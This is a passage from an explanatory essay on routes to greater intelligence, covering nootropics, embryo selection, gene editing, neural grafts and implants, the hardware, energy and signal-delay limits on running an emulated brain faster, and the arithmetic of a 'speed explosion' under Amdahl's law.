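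Three points in two hours is not a meaningful rate of improvement, because the benefit disappears as the body clears the drug and a second dose doesn't add another three points. Even the temporary gain may not help with harder problems. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave methylphenidate, modafinil or dextroamphetamine to 40 volunteers who had to choose the most valuable set of objects that would fit within a weight limit. On the drugs, the volunteers spent longer and tried more moves, but were no more likely to find the best answer.

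*SRG 4*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, says the independent researcher Gwern Branwen is open to the idea that the supplement creatine gives ordinary people 3 extra IQ points. Sandkühler and colleagues (2023) later gave 123 people creatine for six weeks and found differences equivalent to about 1 to 2.5 IQ points, too small to rule out chance.

Any benefit from electrical stimulation through the scalp also comes quickly. Jared Horvath and colleagues (2015) found no reliable cognitive benefit from single sessions of direct current in healthy people. Shrey Grover and colleagues (2023) pooled 102 studies of alternating current, which experimenters can tune to the brain's rhythms, and found small to moderate improvements. Those studies varied in frequency, brain region and task, and some participants were patients, so the average is a poor guide to what a healthy person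 would gain.

### Choosing among embryos

Genetic selection offers larger gains after a much longer delay. In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs and can take a few cells from each embryo for testing. A polygenic score then adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait, and the parents choose the embryo with the highest score. Compared with a random embryo, the expected gain in IQ points is roughly

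*G* = 15 × *i*(*n*) × √(*R*²/2)

Here *R*² is the share of the variation in IQ between unrelated people that the score predicts. The number *i*(*n*) is how far the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. The formula divides by two because the genetic variance between siblings is half of that in the population.

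Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, assumed that the predicted IQs of sibling embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. In the formula, this corresponds to a score that predicts half of all variation in IQ, and no such score exists. According to *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, scores built from common variants can predict at most 14% of the variation, and the score available when the paper was published predicted 4.9%. The table compares Shulman and Bostrom's results with what the formula gives for these two weaker scores.

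| Embryos to choose from | Shulman and Bostrom | Score predicting 14% | Score predicting 4.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 12.9 | 7.6 |

Going from ten embryos to a thousand only about doubles the gain, because each new embryo is less likely to beat the best one so far. A typical IVF cycle yields about five embryos, according to Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*. With five embryos and the 4.9% score, the formula gives 2.7 points. Some embryos die in freezing, fail to implant or miscarry, so parents often can't use the best one. When Gwern modelled these losses for two groups of real patients, using the scores of 2016, the expected gain fell to 0.39 and 0.68 points.

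Predictors have improved since. By 2026, a commercial score predicted about 16% of the variation in a short reasoning test. Its accuracy among siblings implies a gain of about 4 points from choosing among five embryos, or 5 to 6 after correcting for the short test's unreliability. But the developers have kept their method secret, so outsiders can't verify the result.

Researchers build polygenic scores for any trait from data on adults who grew up decades ago, and *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* warns that the same variants may predict less well for embryos that will grow up in a different environment. Selecting for one trait can also change others. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* examined breast-cancer scores in real embryos. It found that sibling embryos' scores usually differed only modestly, and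 it advised against using such screening on its own in routine care. Live Science (2026) reported that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before clinics use it to select embryos.

Selection is followed by a pregnancy and about twenty years of growing up. Spread over that wait, even Shulman and Bostrom's 11.5 points would amount to only 0.6 points per year, and 2.7 points to 0.14. The delay also slows research. Gwern dates the first birth after this kind of screening to mid-2020, so nobody can measure that child's adult IQ until around 2040.

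Embryo selection also does not enhance anyone who already exists. If parents choose the fourth embryo instead of the first, the resulting child is no more intelligent than that child would have been anyway. The gain is the difference between that child and the one the first embryo would have become.

### Iterated selection

Selection could go much further if it ran for several generations. Shulman and Bostrom also estimate that repeatedly selecting the best embryo in ten would add less than 65 IQ points after five generations and less than 130 after ten. These are upper bounds because selection gradually uses up the useful variation. At 25 years per generation, ten generations would take 250 years.

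Iterated embryo selection would avoid most of that wait by running the generations in a laboratory. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) quotes Shulman and Bostrom's description of the procedure. Technicians would select the best embryos, extract stem cells from them, turn those cells into sperm and eggs, and combine these to make the next set of embryos. Shulman and Bostrom expected each batch of sperm and eggs to mature in six months or less, so ten rounds would take up to five years. The final embryo would still need a pregnancy and a childhood, which brings the total to about 26 years. Even if the laboratory work took no time, the total would be about 21 years.

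The procedure doesn't yet exist for humans. Japanese researchers have made eggs from mouse stem cells and produced healthy pups from them, but nobody has done the same with human cells. *Iterated embryo selection* cites a median forecast of 2033 on Metaculus, a forecasting site, for the first live birth from human sperm or eggs made from stem cells. Repeating the cycle reliably would be harder. Gwern points out that very strong selection in each round can discard variants that would have been useful later, so faster early gains can reduce the final gain. A predicted gain of 100 points would also lie far outside the range of the people whose data went into the score, so there is little reason to trust the prediction.

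### Editing an adult's genes

Gene editing could in principle work on someone already alive. Brain cells can't be taken out for editing, so the editing machinery must reach billions of them in place, usually inside a harmless virus. In 2024 the United States approved a treatment in which surgeons infuse such a virus, carrying a working copy of a missing gene, into the brains of patients who can't make enough dopamine. In newborn mice, researchers have gone further and corrected single-letter mutations that cause a severe neurological disease. The treated mice had milder symptoms and lived longer.

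Those treatments repair one broken gene with a large effect. Normal differences in intelligence come from thousands of variants, most of which probably shift IQ by a fraction of a point. If each edit added 0.2 points and the effects added up, gaining 10 points would take 50 correct edits in a large share of the brain's neurons. As Gwern notes, editing also requires knowing which variants cause the difference, while a score used for selection can rely on variants that tend to occur alongside the causal ones. Each extra edit is another chance to damage the wrong stretch of DNA.

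Many of the relevant genes are active while the brain is growing, and changing them in a 40-year-old won't repeat that growth. Changing genes that affect how adult synapses work might still help, perhaps within weeks or months. Nobody has published a trial of gene editing to increase intelligence in healthy adults, so the size of any gain is unknown.

### Adding neurons

In *Cognitive Enhancement and the Identity Objection*, Walker (2008) described two experiments that he thought scientists could already attempt. In the first, surgeons would graft neurons from fetal tissue into the neocortex of a healthy adult volunteer. In the second, scientists would alter genes that control brain growth in a fertilised human egg, so that the child developed a much larger brain. Walker said that nobody could know the outcome, and that the subjects might end up less intelligent than other people.

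Walker's evidence for the first experiment came from patients with Huntington's disease, which destroys neurons deep in the brain. A team had grafted fetal tissue into seven patients, and when one of them died of an unrelated cause 18 months later, the graft had survived and connected to the surrounding tissue. Walker also noted that blind people use parts of the visual cortex to read Braille, which suggests that the cortex can put spare neurons to new uses. But those neurons already have long-distance connections, while grafted neurons have to grow them through a fully developed brain.

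Later work on grafts is encouraging about survival but provides little evidence about ability. Pathologists found that grafts had degenerated in Huntington's patients who died about ten years after their operations, but in two small Parkinson's trials reported in 2025, neurons grown from stem cells survived for at least 18 months and appeared to make dopamine. In adult rats with damage to the visual cortex, grafts of human cortical tissue responded to visual stimuli within three months. The closest result to enhancement is from Xiaoning Han and colleagues (2013), who gave newborn mice human precursors of glia, the brain's supporting cells, and found that the mice learned faster as adults. Nobody has shown that a graft makes a healthy adult human more intelligent.

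Walker's second experiment requires the same wait as embryo selection, and possibly a longer one. Lei Shi and colleagues (2019) gave rhesus monkeys extra copies of a human gene involved in brain growth. The few surviving monkeys did better on a short-term memory test, but their brains also matured more slowly. With so few animals, the evidence is weak, but it suggests that a more capable brain might need a longer childhood.

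### Implants and the speed of the link

Brain implants can begin working much sooner. Nicholas Card and colleagues (2024) placed electrodes in the speech area of a man who could no longer speak clearly. On the first day of use, 25 days after surgery, the system turned his attempted speech into text with 99.6% accuracy using a 50-word vocabulary. The time a brain needs to adjust to an implant may add to that delay.

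Engineers often measure implants by having a person use them to select squares on a grid. Each correct choice among *N* squares counts as log₂(*N* − 1) bits, and each mistake cancels a correct choice. On a grid of 900 squares, one correct choice conveys 9.8 bits. In 2024 Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive an implant from the company Neuralink, reached 8 bits a second. The earlier record was 4.6. A speech implant described by Sean Metzger and colleagues (2023) reached 78 words a minute, which is about 6.5 bits a second if a typist's 120 words a minute counts as 10. These devices restore much of what paralysed people had lost, but an able-bodied typist is still faster.

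In 2025 Paradromics reported a much higher figure, more than 200 bits a second, from an implant in sheep. The company played sequences of tones to the animals and had a computer identify the tones from activity in the hearing area of the brain. This measures how much sensory information the electrodes can read out. A person sending a message still has to decide what to say, and if people make deliberate choices at about 10 bits a second, most of the extra capacity will go unused. Caltech also concluded from its researchers' estimate that a person would communicate through a neural interface no faster than by existing means.

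If someone spends ten hours writing an essay, one of them typing, a perfect implant that removed the typing would still leave nine hours of thinking. Sending information into the brain has a similar problem, since the eyes already deliver far more than anyone can think about. According to *SRG 4*, Bostrom argued that it would be hard for implants to compete with these existing channels and that surgery carries substantial risks. He also thought downloading knowledge from one brain to another was infeasible, because each brain represents concepts differently.

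An implant might still add ability if it did some of the thinking itself. Asking a computer to multiply two large numbers takes only a few dozen bits, and so does receiving the answer. But a phone already provides most of that benefit without surgery, so an implant would have to offer something a phone can't.

Memory implants come closer, because they act on the brain's own circuits and don't need a fast link. Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) recorded the hippocampal activity of epilepsy patients as they memorised images, then stimulated the hippocampus with patterns based on successful trials. Memory improved by about 35%. Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) used a computer to detect when patients were likely to forget a word and stimulated the brain only then, which improved recall by about 15%. The patients already had electrodes for medical reasons. Many people with epilepsy have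 memory problems, so healthy people might gain less. Nobody has shown a lasting rise in general intelligence from an implant.

| Route | Gain | Delay | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra year of school | About 1–5 IQ points | One year | Strong for school-age children, weaker for higher education |
| Methylphenidate or modafinil | Equivalent of 2–3 points, temporary | Hours | Moderate for simple tests, poor for hard problems |
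| Stimulation through the scalp | None to moderate, depending on the method | Minutes to weeks | Mixed |
| Embryo selection | About 3–6 points from five embryos, before IVF losses, in a different individual | About 21 years | Moderate for prediction, none yet from adults |
| Iterated selection | Below 130 points after ten rounds, in a different individual | About 26 years once the method exists | Theoretical |
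| Adult gene editing | Unknown | Perhaps weeks to months | Treatments for disease only |
| Grafted neurons | Unknown | Months to years | Graft survival in patients, better learning in mice |
| Communication implants | None yet for able-bodied people | Weeks | Good for restoring lost abilities |
| Memory implants | 15–35% better recall in patients | Immediate once the device is tuned | Small trials in people with epilepsy |

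## How much faster a mind could run on other hardware

Electronic circuits avoid the delays that ion movement and synaptic gaps cause in the brain, so people who write about brain emulation often estimate that a mind in a computer could think a million times faster than a living person. The estimate compares single parts of a computer with single parts of a brain, and actual simulations are much slower. The largest have about as many neurons as a human brain and run at less than a fiftieth of its speed.

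### The millionfold estimate

The usual argument uses two ratios. A busy neuron fires up to about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor's clock ticks about two billion times a second, ten million times as often. Signals travel at about 100 metres a second in fast axons and about 200 million metres a second in copper wire or optical fibre, two million times as fast. Both ratios are above a million, so a millionfold speed-up looks like a cautious estimate.

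Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, argued in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) that it is physically possible to build a brain that computes a million times faster than ours without making it smaller or colder. Keith Henson reached the same figure in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*. He put the brain's equivalent clock rate at about 200 ticks a second and noted that 200 million ticks a second is slow for a computer.

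The comparison of signal speeds is a fair way to estimate how quickly a message could cross a machine the size of a brain. The comparison of firing rates is misleading because one tick of a processor's clock is long enough only for a simple operation, such as one stage of a multiplication. A processor needs many ticks to simulate how a neuron adds up thousands of inputs between one spike and the next.

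### From fast parts to a whole brain

Most brain simulations advance in small steps. At each step, the computer works out every neuron's new voltage from its previous voltage and the signals that have just arrived. According to Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, simulations of this type update at least once every 0.1 milliseconds of the brain's time, which means 10,000 steps per subjective second. If a processor's clock ticks *f* times a second and each step needs *d* ticks in sequence, the speed-up can't exceed

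*s* = *f* / (10,000 × *d*)

With a clock of 5 billion ticks a second, the speed-up is limited to 50,000 times if each step takes only ten ticks, and to 5,000 times if it takes a hundred. At a millionfold speed-up, each step would have to finish in a tenth of a nanosecond, or half a tick. Adding processors doesn't help, because each step needs the result of the one before. Longer steps would raise the limit but make the simulation less accurate.

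The amount of arithmetic depends on how detailed the simulation is. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the simplest common model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, as a single voltage that rises with input, leaks away, and resets after a spike. Simulating it takes about 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. A model that also tracks the opening and closing of ion channels takes from a few hundred to more than a thousand, and one that divides the neuron into several compartments takes even more. Simulating the synapses often takes more operations than simulating the neurons.

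For a mouse brain, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 0.3 to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. If human neurons needed the same, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would require between 2.6 × 10¹⁶ and 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second to run in real time. The first version of Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 graphics processors that the company xAI built to train language models, could in theory perform about 10²⁰. If arithmetic were the only limit, it could run a human brain roughly 300 to 4,000 times faster than real time.

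Moving the data takes far longer. At 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron, the brain's state would fill 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes, and a simulation that updated everything at every step would have to read all of it 10,000 times per subjective second. Each of the cluster's processors can read about 3,350 gigabytes a second from its own memory. At that rate, the cluster would run the brain about 40 to 80 times slower than real time. This excludes the time needed to send data between processors.

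A program can avoid much of this traffic by updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to cut the traffic by a factor of a hundred or more, though the saving shrinks when many neurons are active at once. They also report that the gap between calculation and data movement has been widening. Every two years over the past two decades, peak arithmetic speed has roughly tripled, while memory speed has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the speed of links between chips by a factor of 1.4.

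### How fast brain simulations run

Two simulations have come close to the human brain in number of neurons. Tadashi Yamazaki and colleagues (2021) simulated a human-sized cerebellum of 68 billion neurons on Japan's K computer. They checked that the model could reproduce a reflex in which the eyes follow a moving scene. The simulation ran 578 times slower than real time.

Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 graphics processors. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the simulation ran 65 times slower than real time when the neurons fired 7 times a second, and 119 times slower when they fired 30 times a second. The model's wiring came from brain scans that divide the brain into cubes 3 millimetres wide, so it represents how strongly regions connect but not which neuron connects to which. Each cortical neuron had about 1,000 incoming synapses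 on average, several times fewer than most estimates for real ones. The model's activity matched brain-scan data fairly well, but brain scans average over many thousands of neurons, so they can't show whether the model's individual neurons behave correctly.

A team from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle modeled a smaller brain in much more detail. In November 2025 it presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the supercomputer Fugaku, which has 158,976 computing nodes (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). The model divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that it ran 32 times slower than real time, and that simulations this detailed are often thousands of times slower. The simulated cortex can't rewire itself, so it can't form lasting memories. It also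 leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how groups of neurons respond, and has only a rough version of the signals from the senses. Arkhipov cautioned that being able to run such a model doesn't make it complete or accurate. The human cortex has about 21 billion neurons, some 2,000 times as many as the simulation.

Simulations of smaller networks have run faster than real time. In 2014 researchers published a model of all the neurons under one square millimetre of cortex, about 100,000 of them with around a billion synapses. Simulating one second of activity took several minutes. Senk and colleagues collected the results of other groups that then competed to run the model faster. The best speed in 2018 was about half of real-time speed. In 2019 a machine called SpiNNaker, which links thousands of low-power processors, matched real time. In 2022 a system of several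 hundred reprogrammable chips ran four times faster than biology, and in 2023 a system with 35 such chips ran twenty times faster than biology.

Part of that progress came from features of the model that a learning brain wouldn't share. Senk and colleagues note that a program can reproduce the right overall activity while giving all the synapses between two groups of neurons the same strength. The 2022 system went further and recalculated the connections from a random-number formula each time instead of storing them. This saves a lot of memory, but learning changes individual synapses, so a simulated mind would have to store each one.

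Intel has claimed a similar speed for a much larger network. It said in 2024 that its Hala Point system could run 1.15 billion simple neurons 20 times faster than a human brain, and smaller networks up to 200 times faster. Hala Point has 128 billion synapses. A human brain has at least 100 trillion, so holding them would take nearly 800 of these machines, and the links between machines would add delays.

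### Chips that imitate neurons directly

The fastest systems reproduce a neuron's voltage in a physical circuit instead of calculating it. In the BrainScaleS chips, developed at Heidelberg University, each neuron is represented by a small circuit whose voltage follows the same equations as the voltage across a neuron's membrane. Because the circuit's capacitors are tiny, they charge and discharge thousands of times faster than a membrane. The circuit changes continuously, so the limit on steps per second doesn't apply.

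BrainScaleS-1 fits 384 chips on one silicon wafer 20 centimetres across. *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware* (2024) reports that it usually runs 10,000 times faster than biology, with up to about 200,000 neurons and 43 million synapses. A chip of the newer BrainScaleS-2 has 512 neurons and 131,072 synapses and runs about 1,000 times faster than biology. In *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system*, Ilmberger and Schemmel (2025) describe how to join many of these chips. Their prototype connected four, and they expect the design to extend to at least 120, which would have about 61,000 neurons.

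Their measurements also show why joining chips is difficult. A spike took between 0.9 and 1.3 microseconds to get from one chip to another. At a speed-up of 1,000, that is about one millisecond of the network's own time, well below the time most neurons take to respond. At a speed-up of one million, it would be about one second. Each spike travelled less than a metre between circuit boards, which takes only about 4 nanoseconds at 200 million metres a second. Nearly all the delay came from packing, routing and unpacking the spike, so better electronics could shorten it a great deal.

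| System | Size of network | Speed compared with biology | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-scale cerebellum, K computer | 68 billion neurons | 578 times slower | The rest of the brain, the shape of neurons |
| Human-scale brain, 14,000 graphics processors | 86 billion neurons | 65–119 times slower | Neuron-by-neuron wiring, the shape of neurons |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku | About 10 million neurons | 32 times slower | Learning, neuromodulators, detailed senses |
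| One square millimetre of cortex, 35 reprogrammable chips | About 100,000 neurons | 20 times faster | Links to other regions, the shape of neurons |
| BrainScaleS-2 | 512 neurons per chip | About 1,000 times faster | Nearly all of a brain's size and chemistry |
| BrainScaleS-1 | Up to 200,000 neurons | Typically 10,000 times faster | Nearly all of a brain's size and chemistry |

The fastest human-scale simulation would need to run 65 million times faster to reach a millionfold speed-up. If arithmetic speed were all that mattered and kept tripling every two years, that would take about 33 years. If the speed of links between chips were the limit, it would take more than a century at their slower rate of improvement. The gap between these figures shows how much depends on moving data quickly. They aren't forecasts, since larger machines or better designs could get there sooner and the trends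 could also stop.

AI systems already produce language much faster than people do. Many commercial language models write 50 to 200 tokens a second, where a token is about three-quarters of an English word. At 100 tokens a second, a model produces 4,500 words a minute, or 28 times the usual rate of human speech. In 2025 the chip company Cerebras advertised about 3,000 tokens a second for one of OpenAI's models, which is more than 800 times the rate of speech. These output speeds don't give a value of *s* for a whole mind. A person may think for an hour before saying one sentence, and a language model may write thousands of words of working to answer a question that an expert answers at once.

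### Signal delay

Even perfect electronics couldn't send signals faster than light. To match a brain's crossing time of 15 milliseconds at 10 metres a second, a signal in a machine at a millionfold speed-up would have to cross in 15 nanoseconds. At 200 million metres a second, it would travel 3 metres in that time. In general, the greatest width for a machine that preserves the brain's timing is

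*L* = 3,000 kilometres / *s*

A mind sped up 1,000 times could therefore run on a machine 3 kilometres wide. At a speed-up of 20 million, the machine could be no wider than the brain itself. The brain's fastest axons make the size limit stricter, because they carry a signal across the brain in about 1.5 milliseconds. To preserve that delay at a millionfold speed-up, those connections would have to fit within 30 centimetres.

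Present hardware is too bulky to run a mind a million times faster than a brain. Providing 100 trillion synapses would take about 2.3 million BrainScaleS-1 wafers. Stacked a centimetre apart, they would fill a cube nearly 10 metres wide. That is small enough for the wafers' usual speed of 10,000 times the brain's, at which the limit is 300 metres, but too big for a million times. Engineers could make the parts smaller, or arrange them so that only neurons that must exchange signals quickly sat close together. If they accepted the longer delays, signals between distant regions would arrive late compared with signals between neighbours, and the mind might no longer work in the same way.

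Communication delays would also separate a fast mind from everyone else. At a millionfold speed-up, a reply from the other side of the Earth would take more than two subjective days to arrive through optical fibre. A reply from the Moon would take about one subjective month, since light makes the round trip in about 2.6 seconds, though Henson puts the wait at two months. He concludes that people running at that speed would gather in places about 300 metres across, where nobody would wait more than two subjective seconds for an answer.

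### Energy and heat

A faster machine does more work per second, so it uses more power and gives off more heat. If the energy needed for each operation stayed the same, power would rise in proportion to the speed-up *s*. A brain uses about 20 watts, so an equally efficient machine running a million times faster would use about 20 megawatts, roughly as much as a small town.

In the cortical-circuit competition, the energy used for each synaptic event, meaning the arrival of one spike at one synapse, fell from nearly 10 microjoules to 0.048. At the lower figure, simulating a brain in which 100 trillion synapses each receive one spike a second would take 4.8 megawatts at ordinary speed. A millionfold speed-up would take 4.8 terawatts, which is more than the world's average electricity generation. The record came from a prototype built with general-purpose chips, and custom chips should do better,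 but even a fiftyfold improvement would leave the sped-up machine needing nearly 100 gigawatts.

Thermodynamics sets the lowest possible figure. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is absolute temperature. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If each arithmetic operation erased a thousand bits, the 2.6 × 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second estimated above would release 0.07 to 1 watt of heat at ordinary speed.

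| Energy use | Power at ordinary speed | Power at a millionfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Best result for the cortical circuit | 4.8 megawatts | 4.8 terawatts |
| Same as the brain | 20 watts | 20 megawatts |
| Landauer's minimum, at 1,000 bits per operation | 0.07–1 watt | 75 kilowatts–1 megawatt |

Thermodynamics therefore allows a millionfold speed-up, but present machines use far more energy than the minimum. Progress used to come almost automatically, because smaller transistors used proportionately less power. Senk and colleagues note that this has been less and less true since transistors reached about 65 nanometres in the mid-2000s. Running the same circuit faster also usually takes a higher voltage, so each operation uses more energy. That is a large part of why clock speeds have risen only slightly since then, while the number of processors on a chip has grown.

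Packing a computer's parts closer together shortens signal delays but makes them harder to cool. A cube 3 metres wide has a surface area of 54 square metres, so if it used 20 megawatts, about 37 watts would have to leave through each square centimetre. That is less than the surface of a powerful processor gives off today, and water flowing through channels inside the cube could carry the heat away. At 4.8 terawatts, each square centimetre would have to give off more than a thousand times as much heat as the Sun's surface does, and no known cooling system could remove it.

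Henson imagined sinking his communities of fast minds in the deep ocean. Each mind would use 20 kilowatts and be cooled by a litre of water a second, which would warm by about 5 degrees. The cooling figures are right, but 20 kilowatts assumes hardware a thousand times more efficient than the brain, and is below even the lowest Landauer figure in the table. Reaching it would take a much simpler emulation or reversible computing, an experimental approach that avoids erasing bits. Reversible circuits lose less energy the more slowly they run, so they suit many slow parts better than a few fast ones.

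### What speed would be worth paying for

People might not choose to run emulations as fast as physics allows. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson tried to work out what speeds emulations would choose if they had to pay for their own hardware. He argued that over a wide range, the cost of running an emulation would be proportional to its speed. The same hardware could run one emulation at 1,000 times ordinary speed or switch among a thousand emulations so that each ran at ordinary speed, so a subjective hour would cost about the same either way.

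This proportionality would fail at both extremes. A very slow emulation would still need memory to store its mind, and the cost of that memory would make each subjective hour more expensive. At very high speeds, designers would run out of ways to divide the work among more processors and would have to use faster, less efficient ones. Between these extremes, the electricity for a subjective hour would cost the same at every speed. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, it would cost about $480 with the best energy figure from the cortical-circuit competition, and a fifth of a cent with the brain's efficiency.

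When a subjective hour costs the same at any speed, other considerations determine how fast an emulation should run. A faster emulation finishes a project sooner and can beat its competitors to market, but it waits subjectively longer for colleagues, deliveries and machines. Hanson guessed that the typical emulation would run at about a thousand times human speed. At that speed, two emulations 10 kilometres apart could talk with a subjective delay of a tenth of a second, which people hardly notice on the telephone. At a million times human speed, they would have to be within 10 metres of each other to have the same delay. He also argued that an emulation controlling a physical body would match its speed to the body's size, since smaller bodies can move and react faster. A mind sped up 1,000 times would suit a body about 2 millimetres tall.

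Hanson's figure of a thousand is a guess about a hypothetical economy, and assumes emulations are cheap enough for many of them to compete for work. His reasoning about cost is more useful than the number, and implies that a single emulation with a rich owner and an urgent problem might run much faster than the typical one.

### Whether the material matters

Everything so far assumes that a computer can feasibly do what a brain does. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), argues that it probably can't. She calls a system practically medium independent if a formal description accounts for its behaviour and engineers could feasibly implement that description in a fundamentally different material. She thinks this is true of digital computers but not of brains.

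Chirimuuta's argument is about efficiency. A method of processing information that works in any material can't exploit the special properties of one. Because energy was limited, evolution favoured processes that exploit the particular behaviour of living cells. Her main example is chemical signalling, which depends on the shapes of particular proteins and how tightly molecules bind to them. A computer has to calculate this behaviour, which a cell's chemistry produces directly. She points out that most brain-inspired chips leave out the chemistry and treat the brain as a network of electrical spikes.

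Other philosophers disagree. As she reports, Gualtiero Piccinini argues that neural computation doesn't depend on its material, and cites the success of artificial neural networks as models of the visual system. Zoe Drayson accepts that the physical properties of neurons affect how they compute, but says that computing, by definition, means carrying out a formal system, which any suitable material could do. Chirimuuta replies that a simplified mathematical model of the brain can be useful even if the brain isn't carrying out that mathematics.

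Speed depends less on this dispute than on how much computation the simulation needs. Even if Drayson is right and a computer could in principle carry out everything a brain does, it might do so extremely slowly. If adding the chemistry multiplied the computation per neuron by a thousand, the same machine would run the mind a thousand times slower. Simulating individual atoms would be far slower still. Zanichelli and colleagues report that such simulations usually cover only billionths of a second, and at best a few millionths, while the processes that matter in an ion channel often take milliseconds or longer.

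An emulation may not need that much detail. The level of a hormone or neuromodulator often changes over several seconds, so a computer might update it ten times per subjective second instead of 10,000. A thousand slow chemicals would then need only as many updates as one voltage. Events at the synapse are faster, but many models replace them with a simple curve for how the receiving neuron's current rises and falls. It would take experiments to find out whether these shortcuts preserve a mind, and nobody has yet tested them on a complete emulation of any animal.

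Another possible reply is that living cells aren't the only medium that can do some of the brain's work without calculating it. The BrainScaleS chips get their speed by exploiting the physics of their own material, though so far mainly for the electrical part of that work. Chirimuuta's argument is also stronger against efficient emulation than against fast emulation, because brains evolved to save energy, which matters less for a machine with its own power station. She accepts that a technological breakthrough could change what is feasible, but thinks speculating about one distracts from what biology can teach.

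The level of detail an emulation needs is still the largest unknown. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain at ordinary speed would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on how much of the biology the emulation had to include. If operations per second were the only limit, the first Colossus cluster could run the simplest of those emulations 100,000 times faster than a living brain, and the most detailed one ten billion times slower.

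## Whether faster thinking gives faster self-improvement

A mind on faster hardware could design still faster hardware, move onto it, and finish the next round of design in less calendar time. Chalmers calls the runaway version of this process a speed explosion and traces the argument to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff.

### The speed explosion

Yudkowsky gave a short version of the argument in 1996, when computing speed was doubling about every two years. He assumed that each doubling takes two years of the designers' work, counted in subjective time. If minds as able as human engineers took over the work and ran on the chips they designed, their first doubling would take two calendar years. They would then think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year and the one after that six months. The total is

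2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, nearly all of them at the end. A day and a half before the four years were up, the designers would be about a thousand times faster than at the start. Two minutes before, they would be about a million times faster.

In a pure speed explosion, the designers get faster but no better at designing, unlike in Good's intelligence explosion. Chalmers thinks the two processes would work well together. He imagines that two subjective years of work produce a machine that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. After twenty rounds, the machines would be about a million times faster but only about 6.7 times as intelligent, assuming intelligence can be measured on a scale where a 10% increase is meaningful.

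Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would eventually stop the speed doublings. Intelligence could still grow very quickly after that. If speed levelled off at a million times the human rate and each round still took two subjective years, a round would last 63 seconds and intelligence would double about every eight minutes. This growth would be exponential, so intelligence would never become infinite.

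The sum also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought. If each one takes *r* times as much as the one before, and *r* is less than 2, the total becomes

4 / (2 − *r*) years

With *r* at 1.5, the explosion takes eight years. With *r* at 2, the extra work exactly cancels the extra speed, so every doubling takes two calendar years. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that keeping up the doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over about twenty doublings, that increase gives an *r* of about 1.15 and a total of under five years. The calculation is crude, because needing more researchers isn't the same as needing more time, and denser chips haven't had much faster clocks since the mid-2000s. But it suggests that harder design problems alone wouldn't prevent a speed explosion.

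Manufacturing is a more serious obstacle. A new chip takes roughly three months to make, however quickly its designers think. Adding three months to every round stretches the first twenty doublings from four years to nine, with the later ones arriving at three-month intervals. If every round also needed a new factory that took two years to build, the twenty doublings would take almost fifty years.

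### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job leaves the rest of the job as slow as before. Suppose thinking takes up a share *p* of the time that a project needs at human speed, and only the thinking gets faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

The table gives the result for several shares and speeds.

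| Share of project time spent thinking | Thought 10 times faster | Thought 1,000 times faster | Thought a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

A ten-year project that is nine-tenths thinking would still take a year if thinking ran a million times faster. The researcher would finish the nine years of thinking in under five minutes and spend a million subjective years waiting for the rest. A project would get half the benefit of that speed-up only if work other than thinking took up no more than about 32 seconds of each original year.

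The share of research time spent thinking varies widely between fields. A pure mathematician needs little except thought, while someone testing a drug to improve memory has to wait for people to take it. If developing the drug takes twelve years, seven of them in clinical trials, then infinitely fast thinking can't bring the total below seven years unless it also shortens the trials. If an embryo-selection researcher thinks for a year and then waits 21 years for the child to grow up, faster thinking can shorten the total by about 5% at most.

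Amdahl's formula assumes that the faster thinker follows the same steps as the slower one, which is probably too pessimistic. Someone with thousands of subjective years between results could analyse old data more thoroughly and choose each experiment more carefully. If this halved the outside work in the nine-tenths case, the gain would rise from tenfold to twentyfold. Researchers can also run experiments side by side. Testing a hundred compounds for a month each takes more than eight years in sequence, but a month with enough money and equipment to test them all at once.

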